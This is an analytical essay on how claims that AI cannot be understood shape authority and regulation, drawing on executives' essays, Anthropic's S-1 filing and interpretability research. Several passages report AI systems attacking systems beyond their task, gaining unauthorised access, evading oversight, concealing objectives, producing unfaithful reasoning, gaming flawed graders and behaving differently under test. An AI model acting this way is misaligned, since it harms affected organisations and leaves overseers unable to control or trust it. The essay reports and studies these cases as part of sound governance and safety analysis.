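# How claims that AI cannot be understood affect who decides about it

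## What opacity, authority and capture mean

An opacity claim is a public statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) model is incomprehensible or alien, or that its developers grew it rather than built it. Developers, critics of the industry and government officials make such claims, mostly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An opacity claim also bears on who should make decisions about the technology. If nobody understands a model, a legislature does not know whom to consult, an inspector does not know what to inspect, and a bank may tell a customer that it cannot explain why the model gave a loan application a low score.

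Philosophers of science have written about opacity since at least the 1990s, beginning with computer simulations. Sociologists, economists and political scientists have spent longer studying how experts win authority and how industries influence their regulators.

### How a large language model is made

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Engineers write its architecture, the sequence of arithmetic operations that turns input into output. The architecture contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values. Engineers also choose the training text and write an objective. In the first stage of training, the objective is usually to minimize a penalty, L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), which grows whenever the model gives a low probability to the word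 xₜ that actually came next. The training code works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower L, then shifts the weight in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later stages adjust the weights towards other objectives, such as answers that human raters prefer or programs that pass their tests. No engineer picks the value of any single weight or writes a rule for translating French, which is why people say that developers grow a model. "Grow" is a fair description of how the weights are set, but people choose the architecture, the data and the objective, and decide when to stop training and whether to sell the result.

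### Kinds of opacity

A system is opaque when someone who needs to know how it reaches its outputs cannot find out. In a 2016 paper, *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell gave three reasons for opacity. The first is secrecy, as when a credit-scoring company withholds its formula as a trade secret. The second is a lack of technical training. A person who has lost a welfare benefit might obtain the source code of the program that calculated it and still be unable to read the code. The third is a mismatch between the mathematics and human reasoning, which Burrell illustrated with a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person would explain that a figure is an 8 because it has two closed loops. The network's weights do not divide the task into loops and strokes, so even a skilled programmer with full access cannot find such an explanation in them.

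A court order can end secrecy, and a hired expert can make up for a lack of training, but neither removes the mismatch. A commercial language model usually involves all three kinds of opacity. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) lists only two, complexity and proprietary withholding, and observes that they differ in law but affect the public in much the same way, since either way people get no reasons that they can assess. That similar effect makes them easy to confuse. A company that says nobody understands its model may be describing the weights accurately while withholding training data and test results that its staff do understand.

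Much of the philosophical work on opacity starts from a definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009), a paper about scientific computing. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter for justifying its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of them. Humphreys thinks most simulations are essentially opaque to people because the computer performs so many steps so quickly that no person or group could reproduce them. To say that nobody understands an AI model today is to say that it is currently opaque to everyone. Someone who adds that nobody ever could is claiming essential opacity, which requires an argument about human limits as well as a report on the state of research.

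The weak point in this definition is the word "relevant". *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) argues this using the example of a climate simulation. If the relevant steps are the large ones, each of which solves the equations for one moment in time, there are fairly few of them. Scientists can know them because the results appear in the output, so the simulation is not opaque. If the steps are single additions, there are too many for anyone to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had tried to repair the definition by asking whether a person could check the process by hand. Beisbart finds that too narrow and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans have difficulty knowing and understanding why its outcomes arise. By this definition, one model can be more opaque than another, or less opaque than it was last year.

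What is relevant also depends on who is asking. An engineer looking for a fault may need to trace a calculation through the network, while a rejected loan applicant needs to know which facts counted against the application, and a safety regulator may need only a reliable estimate of how often the system fails. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, includes this in the definition of opacity by asking whether the responsible decision-maker can survey the steps in time to use them. By this definition, a model that a research team could explain after six months is still opaque to a benefits officer who must decide a case this afternoon.

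Schliesser also points out that governments have lived with opacity for centuries. No single official can survey the whole of a large bureaucracy, and auditors and courts exist partly to cope with that. On this view, language models make an old governance problem worse rather than create a new kind, because people learn less when the models fail. After an air crash, investigators reconstruct the causes from the flight recorder and the wreckage, but Schliesser sees no equivalent yet for a language model.

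### Opaque systems and claims of opacity

A system's opacity does not depend on whether anyone calls it opaque. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts the systems that governments use into five types: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. People write the decision rules for hand-coded systems, while the other types learn from data. Rystrøm and colleagues warn against research that opens with the dangers of black-box risk scores and then examines a rule-based eligibility calculator, because the reader carries over assumptions about opacity that do not hold for the calculator.

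Readable rules can still do harm. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone unemployed for more than six months straight, which may discriminate against women who have taken maternity leave. Thousands of such rules can be too many for any official to keep in mind. But someone can at least find a harmful rule and dispute it.

Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, note that people use "black box" both as a diagnosis, that we do not know how the thing works, and as a political complaint, that this ignorance blocks public scrutiny. They think the complaint does not follow from the diagnosis. Publishing code may leave the public no wiser, while Uber drivers have worked out tactics for gaming surge pricing without ever seeing the algorithm. A defendant at a single bail hearing, however, cannot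 learn as a driver does from hundreds of fares. Still, the example gives a reason to ask separately whether an opacity claim is true and what it does for the person who makes it, since a claim may be true and very convenient for the speaker, or false but sincere.

### Decisions about AI and decisions made with AI

"AI decisions" can mean decisions *about* AI or decisions made *with* it. In decisions about AI, a fairly small number of executives, legislators and regulators determine whether to train a model, whether to release it and what rules should apply to it. In decisions made with AI, an official or a company uses a system's output to decide how to treat someone, as when a bank refuses credit, a judge consults a risk score before setting bail, or an agency stops a benefit.

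A regulator considering the release of a model wants to know how it will behave in all sorts of uses, including some that nobody has tried, while a person refused credit wants to know the reason for that one decision. The technology often differs too. Opacity claims are usually about the most capable general-purpose models, which the industry calls frontier models, but a bail score may come from a short formula with a few inputs. The fact that nobody can fully explain a frontier model doesn't mean that nobody can explain the bail score.

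A full explanation of a model would not settle who ought to decide about it. Abiri separates alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives safely, from legitimacy, the belief among people subject to a power that its holders exercise it rightfully. Abiri's main evidence that one can exist without the other is social media. The platforms widened access to speech and audiences, but much of the public still came to ask why a handful of companies should set the rules. Similarly, people could dispute a company's right to choose a model's objectives even if the model were accurate and thoroughly understood. The rules of conduct that a developer trains into a general-purpose model also carry over into the decisions that others later make with it.

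### Authority, jurisdiction and boundary work

A person or organisation has epistemic authority on a subject when others believe their claims about it on the assumption that they know the subject. This differs from legal power. In a case about a collapsed bridge, the judge has the legal power to decide, and the engineer who testifies has the epistemic authority. The judge defers when accepting the engineer's judgment in place of the court's own. Humphreys also applies the idea to machines, and holds that computers are now better epistemic authorities than people in a growing number of sciences. In opacity claims, the authority at issue mostly belongs to people: developers, academic researchers, officials, and those with experience of being affected by AI.

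Authority over a subject can become a recognised right to handle it. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott described professions as rivals for jurisdiction, the accepted claim to be the group that deals with a given kind of problem. Doctors have jurisdiction over disease, for example, while psychiatrists, clergy and social workers have competed for jurisdiction over unhappiness. A profession claims jurisdiction by diagnosing problems in its own terms, reasoning about them and treating them, and it then seeks recognition in law, public opinion and the workplace. Abbott gave special weight to the reasoning, which he called inference. Practitioners need it when the link between diagnosis and treatment is obscure, and outsiders find it hard to copy, so some obscurity can help a profession. For AI, the open question is whether jurisdiction belongs to computer scientists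 alone or also to lawyers, safety engineers, social scientists and the regulators of each industry that uses it.

Any such contest is partly an argument over who counts as an expert. Thomas Gieryn named this boundary work. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) treated the line between science and everything else as a practical matter for scientists, who draw it to gain intellectual authority and careers, to deny both to people they label pseudoscientists, and to keep politicians out of their research. Scientists move the line to suit the occasion. In one of Gieryn's cases, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed the practical usefulness of science when contrasting it with religion, and its theoretical purity when contrasting it with the work of engineers and mechanics.

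People who do boundary work need not be acting in bad faith, and a boundary that suits them may also be correct. Opacity claims are an unusual form of boundary work, because experts normally gain authority by saying what they know. A developer who admits to not understanding a model might lose standing. But the admission might instead mark the developer as one of the few people close enough to the technology to appreciate how strange it is, which would put outsiders at a further disadvantage. Finding out which happens requires evidence about how audiences respond.

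### Regulatory capture

Critics often suspect that AI companies use opacity claims to bend regulation in their favour. The best-known theory of how industries do this comes from the economist George Stigler. He argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, which then operates mainly for that industry's benefit. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railroads chiefly over short distances, and Stigler found that limits were stricter where the average rail haul was short, and looser where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheeled trucks among 48 states. Stigler also expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over the entry of new rivals.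 Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers have associated the article with that idea ever since.

The trouble with inferring capture from who benefits is that every policy benefits somebody, so a search for winners always succeeds. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore set a stricter standard. On their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

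- offer an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry acted, with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

For the first step Carpenter has suggested, in an article for ProMarket, reading the public interest from the statutes that a legislature has passed.

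By this standard, neither a motive nor a revealing document is enough on its own to prove capture. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president about the federal commission that regulated railroads, advising him "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that one interested observer predicted capture.

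Suppose an AI company tells a regulator that nobody can explain its model, and the regulator drops a draft rule that would have required explanations. The company gains, but if its claim was true and the rule was unworkable, the public may have lost nothing. If the company was sincere but wrong, the regulator's failure was deference to a mistaken expert, not capture. A finding of capture would need evidence that the company knowingly pushed the rule away from the public interest, such as internal records showing that its engineers could have supplied the explanations. Carpenter and Moss concede that this standard will miss some real cases, but they accept it because they think careless accusations are far more common.

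They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Where it is weak, the public is still better off with the regulation than with none. Capture can also lead to less regulation as easily as more. "Corrosive" capture leaves rules or enforcement weaker than the statute intended. A company could use an opacity claim to seek more regulation, by arguing that models are too dangerous for newcomers to build, or less, by arguing that a duty to explain them is impossible to meet.

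Cultural capture, a term from James Kwak's chapter in the same volume, comes closest to the worry about words such as "grown" and "alien". Regulators who deal with an industry every day may take on its vocabulary and assumptions without noticing. Carpenter and Moss apply the same test to this as to other forms of capture. Officials' descriptions of models as alien would be evidence of capture if companies had deliberately spread the idea for their own benefit and policy had moved against the public as a result, but not if officials were only repeating what most people in the field say.

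## Who says AI is grown, alien or incomprehensible, and what they ask for

Some of the best-known claims that AI is opaque come from senior people at the companies that make the models. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Jakub Pachocki is the chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both have written that developers do not fully understand their own models, and went on to make requests of governments and rival companies.

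### The statements and the requests

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand their own creations, and that these people are "right to be concerned". When a language model summarises a financial document, he wrote, developers have no idea "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses one word over another. He quoted Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, who likes to say that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

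Amodei wrote the essay to promote interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, in one medium-sized model, though Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion. They had also traced how a model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin". Amodei bet that within five to ten years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models.

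In 2025 he called for more researchers to join the field and for "light-touch" rules that would make companies disclose their safety practices. He also wanted the United States to restrict chip exports to China, because a lead of a year or two would give democracies time to improve interpretability before the most powerful models arrived. He opposed a legal duty to examine the inside of a model, since nobody yet knew what such a law should require.

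By June 2026 Amodei wanted binding regulation. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and proposed rules like those of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Independent testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

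In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026, Pachocki wrote that "AI is grown more than designed", because it results from repeating a simple optimization step on an enormous amount of computing power. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but its overall action "evades a description we can fully understand". OpenAI has mainly checked on its models by reading their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Pachocki reported that OpenAI can rely on this less and less, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

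He concluded that no company has solved these problems well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes it will become common for companies to slow down voluntarily until safety standards are shared across the industry. He wants those standards to become mandatory and be enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies, and he wants governments to coordinate with each other.

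Six days later, Amodei (2026) made a similar appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He cited recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. He also asked companies in democracies to agree on limits, and governments to seek an agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in November, including a "speed limit" on self-improvement. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

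Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, call for an international ban on building AI smarter than people. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rests on the idea that developers grow AI rather than craft it. They argue that engineers understand the training process but not the AI it produces, and so cannot choose what it will want.

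### Incomprehensible, grown and alien

Something can fit one of the words "grown", "alien" and "incomprehensible" without fitting the others, though people often treat them as interchangeable. A bank may depend on old software that programmers wrote line by line but nobody on staff now understands. A dog grows, and its owner could not explain its brain, but few owners find their dogs alien. Each word also affects a different question about authority.

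The claim that AI is incomprehensible bears on who can judge a model. Both executives say only that people do not fully or precisely understand models, and neither says this will always be so. In the terms Humphreys used for simulations, they describe models as opaque now, without claiming that they are essentially opaque. Taken literally, the claim applies to developers too, but only people with access to the models can say which parts remain unexplained.

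Amodei called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". In a footnote, though, he listed other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, including snowflakes, human brains and economies. Governments routinely regulate economies, sometimes badly, and people don't treat the difficulty of economics as a reason to let only banks judge banking.

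Companies that develop AI are responsible for what it does, whether it is described as "grown" or built. They set the conditions for training, much as a gardener picks the species and the trellis, in Amodei's comparison, even if it can seem that no one chose the behaviour that emerged. Many legal systems hold the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for injuries although nobody designed the animal. When an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in AI development, the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues replied that responsibility for what such systems do lies with the companies that build them. But growing a model does change the kind of fault to look for. An investigator may find no faulty line of code, and would have to ask whether the company tested enough, ignored warnings or released the model too early.

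Pachocki calls machine intelligence "alien" because it comes from a very different process from human intelligence, so nobody can assume that a model will extend a principle to new situations as a person would. This is a good reason to doubt that some existing expertise applies to AI. A psychologist's questionnaire, or a judge's sense of when a witness is lying, may not work on a model. But much of the relevant expertise concerns companies and computer networks rather than minds. An accident investigator can still establish who knew about a fault and when, and a security auditor can check who has access to the weights.

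The executives themselves often draw on established fields. Pachocki compares interpretability to neuroscience. Amodei invites neuroscientists to work on interpretability and describes its goal as an "MRI for AI". He also borrows the idea of embedded evaluators from banking supervision and that of product testing from aviation. If all these comparisons are useful, the technology is strange in some respects and familiar in others, and calling it "alien" doesn't specify which.

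### The missing premise

Opacity claims often appear in arguments of this form:

1. Nobody fully understands how frontier models produce their outputs.
2. Therefore a certain group should decide about them, or a certain policy is right.

The second statement does not follow from the first, which describes only the state of knowledge. To reach a conclusion about who should have power, a speaker also needs a premise about what people ought to do when nobody understands AI. For example, in essays from 2025 and 2026, Amodei held that understanding lagged behind capability, but he recommended different policies each year. He says the evidence of danger had changed in between, above all because of what a model called Claude Mythos Preview had shown about AI and computer security.

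At least four conclusions are in circulation, and each needs its own second premise:

- *Leave it to the developers.* Whoever understands a technology least badly should decide about it.
- *Impose outside checks.* Nobody should expose others to a serious risk on their own assurance alone, and outsiders can test a system that they cannot explain.
- *Stop.* An error could be irreversible, and a halt would prevent more harm than it caused.
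- *Legislate little.* Rules written in ignorance do more damage than waiting for better knowledge.

Neither Amodei nor Pachocki asks for decisions to be left entirely to developers, but that is what happens when nobody else acts. The 2025 proposal came close to it, because companies would have chosen their own safety methods and published them. Much of developers' advantage in knowledge over outsiders comes from access to unreleased models and internal test results, which they could share. Technical knowledge also does not settle how much risk other people should bear. People living downstream of a dam, for example, have a claim to help decide what chance of failure is acceptable, even though an engineer may be best able to estimate that chance.

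Leaving decisions to developers would, in Anthropic's case, mean leaving them mostly to a small group of founders, trustees and directors. According to the cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. A trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest, will elect a majority of the board.

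The case for outside checks rests partly on a moral principle, familiar from medicine and aviation, that manufacturers should not certify their own products unaided. It also rests on a factual claim that is harder to establish, that outsiders can check a system without fully understanding its internals. In VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, the AI researcher Sayash Kapoor described a "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that nobody can responsibly use or regulate a system without that understanding. He pointed out that most technologies are approved because they perform reliably under real conditions. For example, doctors have prescribed some drugs for decades on the strength of clinical trials while the mechanism remained uncertain.

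But a language model, unlike a drug, might behave differently because it is being tested. Amodei compared testing a model for deceit by talking to it with asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. The answer may contain some information, but it is unreliable. If models can conceal what they are doing, opacity makes an outside tester's results less reliable, as well as the developer's. Outsiders can more reliably check whether the company ran the tests it promised, reported incidents and protected the weights, which they can do without understanding how a neural network works internally.

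Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for stopping depends less on ignorance of how AI works than on a prediction that a sufficiently capable system would pursue aims nobody chose and wipe out humanity in the process, so there would be no second chance. Ignorance makes the probability of disaster harder to estimate, which is a reason for caution, but it does not make the probability high. Amodei similarly wrote in 2025 that opacity makes it hard to find evidence for the danger and to know how dangerous models are.

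There is some evidence that training can make a model behave more as intended. Pachocki calls OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, though he adds that alignment may not stay ahead of capability. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that good behavior in a weaker model is little evidence of how a stronger one will behave.

The case for stopping also depends on whether a halt would work. Amodei objects that authoritarian states would carry on, and that researchers learn how to make models safe by studying capable ones. He thinks safety research during a pause in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The first objection would be much weaker if governments could verify a halt. The second is a better argument for continuing to study existing models than for building stronger ones.

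Amodei has described AI as complex, changing and impossible to understand entirely, and an essay in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, urges legislators to "heed and match his humility". The essay criticizes many bills for treating AI as a fixed, uniform technology and defining it in ways that may not fit the next generation of models.

That is a fair criticism of badly drafted definitions. But it justifies legislating little only if waiting does little harm, and someone who does not know what a model will do cannot be confident that it will do no harm before the next legislative session. Amodei accepted a version of the argument for 2023 and 2024, when he feared that early laws would impose pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He gave it up in 2026 because he thought the dangers had arrived. Some rules also need little foresight. Legislators can require reports of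 serious incidents, for example, without predicting which incidents will occur.

### What Anthropic tells different audiences

Anthropic has described the same limits on its knowledge to investors, legislators, customers and the public, with different emphasis each time. The fullest description, for investors, is in the prospectus (form S-1) it filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares on the stock market. The section on risks is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in the filing that Meta, the owner of Facebook, made when it went public, according to a chart accompanying *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

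*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's warnings to investors, including that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic said its models have become better at getting round oversight and may work too fast for human reviewers to follow. During security tests, four models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems, although the company found no evidence that they had pursued goals beyond the assigned task. Models now write much of Anthropic's code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could corrupt the work meant to detect it. Anthropic also warned that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" because models have learned to conceal their objectives.

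Anthropic presents AI to legislators more as a dangerous product than as a mystery. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares models with aeroplanes and bases its case for regulation on risks that a qualified third party can test for. This suits legislators, who can require tests but can do little with a warning that nobody understands what is being tested. The case doesn't mention that the tests may become less informative, a problem investors heard about four months later.

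For customers, opacity is a shortcoming that Anthropic hopes to fix. According to the 2025 essay, some lenders cannot use language models for mortgage assessments because the law requires them to explain their decisions. Anthropic would therefore try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" in industries that need explanations. This is in slight tension with Amodei's appearance in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, where he presented the early investment in interpretability as proof of the company's principles because the work then had little or no commercial value. Both can be true, since research with little commercial value may later become a product. But once it does, Anthropic earns money from customers' belief that models are hard to understand and that it can explain them better than its rivals.

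Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* gives the general public a gentler account. It compares a model's artificial neurons to letters of the alphabet, most of which mean nothing until they combine into words. According to the sheet, nobody yet knows how this alphabet fits together, but the company has a technique for deciphering it. Readers would probably think of AI as a difficult code that experts are breaking.

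These accounts do not directly contradict each other, because a model can be hard to explain, testable for some dangers and partly open to interpretation. The clearest tension is between Anthropic's earlier and later statements. In 2025 Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, but by late 2026 the company was warning shareholders in its S-1 that its measurements of alignment might get worse. The change could equally reflect the different audience or what Anthropic learned in the intervening eighteen months. It would be better to compare the S-1 with what the company told a legislature or a large customer in the same month.

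Two commentators criticize the filing for other reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating misalignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that it contains little about risks to people other than investors, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. Securities law partly explains both complaints. It requires a company to describe what might reduce the value of its shares, so the filing discusses harm to the public mainly as a cause of lawsuits, lost customers or uninsurable losses.

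### Sincerity and strategy

Critics of the industry suspect that such warnings serve the companies. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of doom and promises of abundance as the same sales pitch, since both portray the product as immensely powerful. The AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that the industry uses the prospect of human-level AI to push aside ordinary political questions, such as who profits. Others allege regulatory capture, as David Sacks did in 2025 while he was the White House's AI adviser.

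Defenders of the companies reply that a firm seeking profit would be unlikely to ask the government for power to block its products. This argument is somewhat persuasive, especially against the simplest account of regulatory capture. Stigler expected powerful industries to seek rules that keep out new rivals, but Amodei's testing proposal covers only models above a certain size, and according to Lawfare he has repeatedly insisted on sparing smaller companies. The proposal could still be self-interested, because a rule for the largest models may suit a company that already has the staff to comply with it.

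A request goes more against the speaker's interest when it binds only the speaker than when it binds competitors too. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every rival slows down equally, each keeps its place and saves money on computing power. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will accept the embedded evaluators on its own, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Accepting the evaluators is better evidence of sincerity than calling for pacing, because Anthropic did it before its competitors had to. The evaluators also address a weakness of the company's own safety reports, which Amodei acknowledged in a passage quoted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

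It is hard to tell from the companies' conduct whether they sincerely want to slow down. Two days after Pachocki's essay, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported OpenAI's statement that its AI agents now do three days of work for every one that its human researchers do. A critic would say that OpenAI is warning about a race while trying to win it. Pachocki had anticipated this charge, writing that OpenAI pursues self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, and that this does not make acceleration the right choice for the field as a whole. A company that sincerely wants every company to slow down may still race while the others do, and so may one that only wants to appear responsible. If a binding limit were about to pass, only the sincere company would support it.

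According to the website The State of AI, Anthropic could for years discuss existential risk with little consequence, and doing so even helped to distinguish its products, until the company had to describe its risks in a securities filing signed by its officers and directors. The filing lists extinction as a risk factor, but that reveals little about what the directors believe. Shareholders may sue over a danger that a company left out, but seldom over one that it listed and that never occurred, so lawyers have reason to include everything. Personal statements are more informative. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10 percent, and said that the company does "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence.

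Records that the companies did not write for an audience, such as internal messages, would be better evidence. They could show that the companies made the claim strategically, and they could supply the proof of intent that Carpenter and Moss require for regulatory capture. If the messages instead expressed the same bafflement as the essays, the critics would have to drop the charge of bad faith, but they could still object to who benefits.

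Another test of sincerity is whether speakers narrow their claims that AI is opaque as interpretability improves, and stop asking for exemptions that depended on those claims. In 2025 Amodei opposed compulsory examination of models' internals, arguing that the methods were immature. If they mature on his schedule, a company that made this argument sincerely will accept such a requirement. Finding a new reason to refuse would give critics grounds to doubt the company's sincerity.

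Amodei and Pachocki may believe what they have written, while colleagues in sales or government relations at their companies may use the same words because they are persuasive.

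## How much about a model is unknown, and how much is withheld

Only research can uncover what nobody knows about a model, but a law or a change in company policy could make public within months what its developer knows but has not published.

### What developers know

A company that trains a frontier model has the training data, the code and the objective for each stage of training, and it can read every weight exactly. It also has the results of its own tests, including any it did not publish, and usually some record of how customers use the model. No single employee knows all of this, but the company can look it up.

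Developers partly know how their choices shape a model's abilities. Pachocki believes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research by focusing on it, and says the company has not done so because automating AI research seemed more urgent. But he also describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them, and says these results get harder to interpret as models become more capable.

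Nobody can yet fully explain why a model gave a particular answer, or reliably predict how it will behave in situations unlike its training. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalization, the way behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations, and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. His example is the attack that OpenAI's agents made on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents kept to a rule against social engineering (tricking people into giving access) but went against the spirit of other values they had learned in training. OpenAI had the code and all the weights, but still could not calculate in advance which rules the agents would follow.

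### Tracing a single answer

Anthropic's researchers have a method for explaining individual answers, which they call attribution graphs. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight commercial model at the time. The main obstacle is that a single artificial neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. The method gets round this in five steps:

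1. The researchers train a second network, the replacement model, to imitate the original. In place of neurons it has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any moment.
2. They look at passages of text that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "Texas" or "say a capital".
3. They enter a prompt. Wherever the replacement's activity differs from the original's, they add an "error node", which makes up the difference but which they cannot interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which move information from one word to another, without explaining them.
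4. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer, discard the weak contributions, and group related features by hand. The resulting diagram is the attribution graph.
5. They return to the original model, suppress or boost a group of features, and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

Amodei's example of Dallas, Texas and Austin comes from this work. To test whether the model reached "Austin" through "Texas", the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" features they had found with a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised the sentence about Dallas would have had no intermediate step to swap. The graph also contained a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so even on this easy question the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step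 reasoning.

Some findings bear more directly on safety. In one case the model wrote out its working for a problem, but the graph indicated that it had started from its intended answer and made up an intermediate value to fit. The researchers also studied a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to please the flawed programs that grade answers during training, and found features for those flaws active in every conversation. But they already knew about that aim, and someone inspecting a new model would not have such knowledge.

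Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they call this hard to quantify and "satisfying" was their own judgment. Even the successes explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. If a model rejected someone's loan application, that person could not count on the method giving such insight into the decision. The researchers also warn of a very significant chance of missing the computation that matters for safety, so an inspector who finds no problem should be only slightly more confident that the model is safe.

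The method is also slow. A trained researcher usually needs one or two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, and longer to check it. An accident investigator could spend that long on one answer, but nobody could do it for every answer a popular chatbot gives.

### Interpretability in late 2026

The estimate of a quarter dates from March 2025. Companies have since put more effort into the problem, and the tools for explaining models have improved, but the models have improved too. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, that by September 2026 every frontier developer had a team working out what its own models were doing. They also quote Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who wrote that auditing models for alignment "is starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, including ones that use interpretability.

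Outsiders have some tools of their own. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which VandeHei and Allen describe as the largest open set so far. It works on Gemma 3, a family of fairly small models whose weights anyone can download. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, explain its basic tool, the sparse autoencoder. This takes the list of numbers x that represents activity at one point in the model and rewrites it as a much longer list f(x), most of whose entries are zero. From f(x) it then rebuilds an approximation of the original, x̂. Training minimizes

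L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

where ‖x − x̂‖² measures the error in the reconstruction, ‖f(x)‖₀ counts the features in use, and λ sets the price of each additional feature. A high price produces a short account that a person can read but that leaves more out. A low price produces a more accurate account with too many parts to follow.

The philosopher Rémy Demichelis thinks something like this trade-off is unavoidable. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) concludes that complete transparency is a vain hope, because an explanation has to contain less than the thing it explains, as a map must be smaller than the country. That may well be true, but an overseer can often manage without complete transparency. For example, Demichelis describes an image classifier that learned to recognise wolves by the snow in the background. Somebody who knows only that about the classifier has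 enough reason not to use it.

Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of models with between 270 million and 27 billion weights. But only the two smallest sizes have tools that follow features across all the layers at once, like those Anthropic used for attribution graphs. McDougall and colleagues explain that these tools need much more computation, which grows with the square of the number of layers without special engineering. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* also says that the team has given fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though the team hopes others will find the tools useful.

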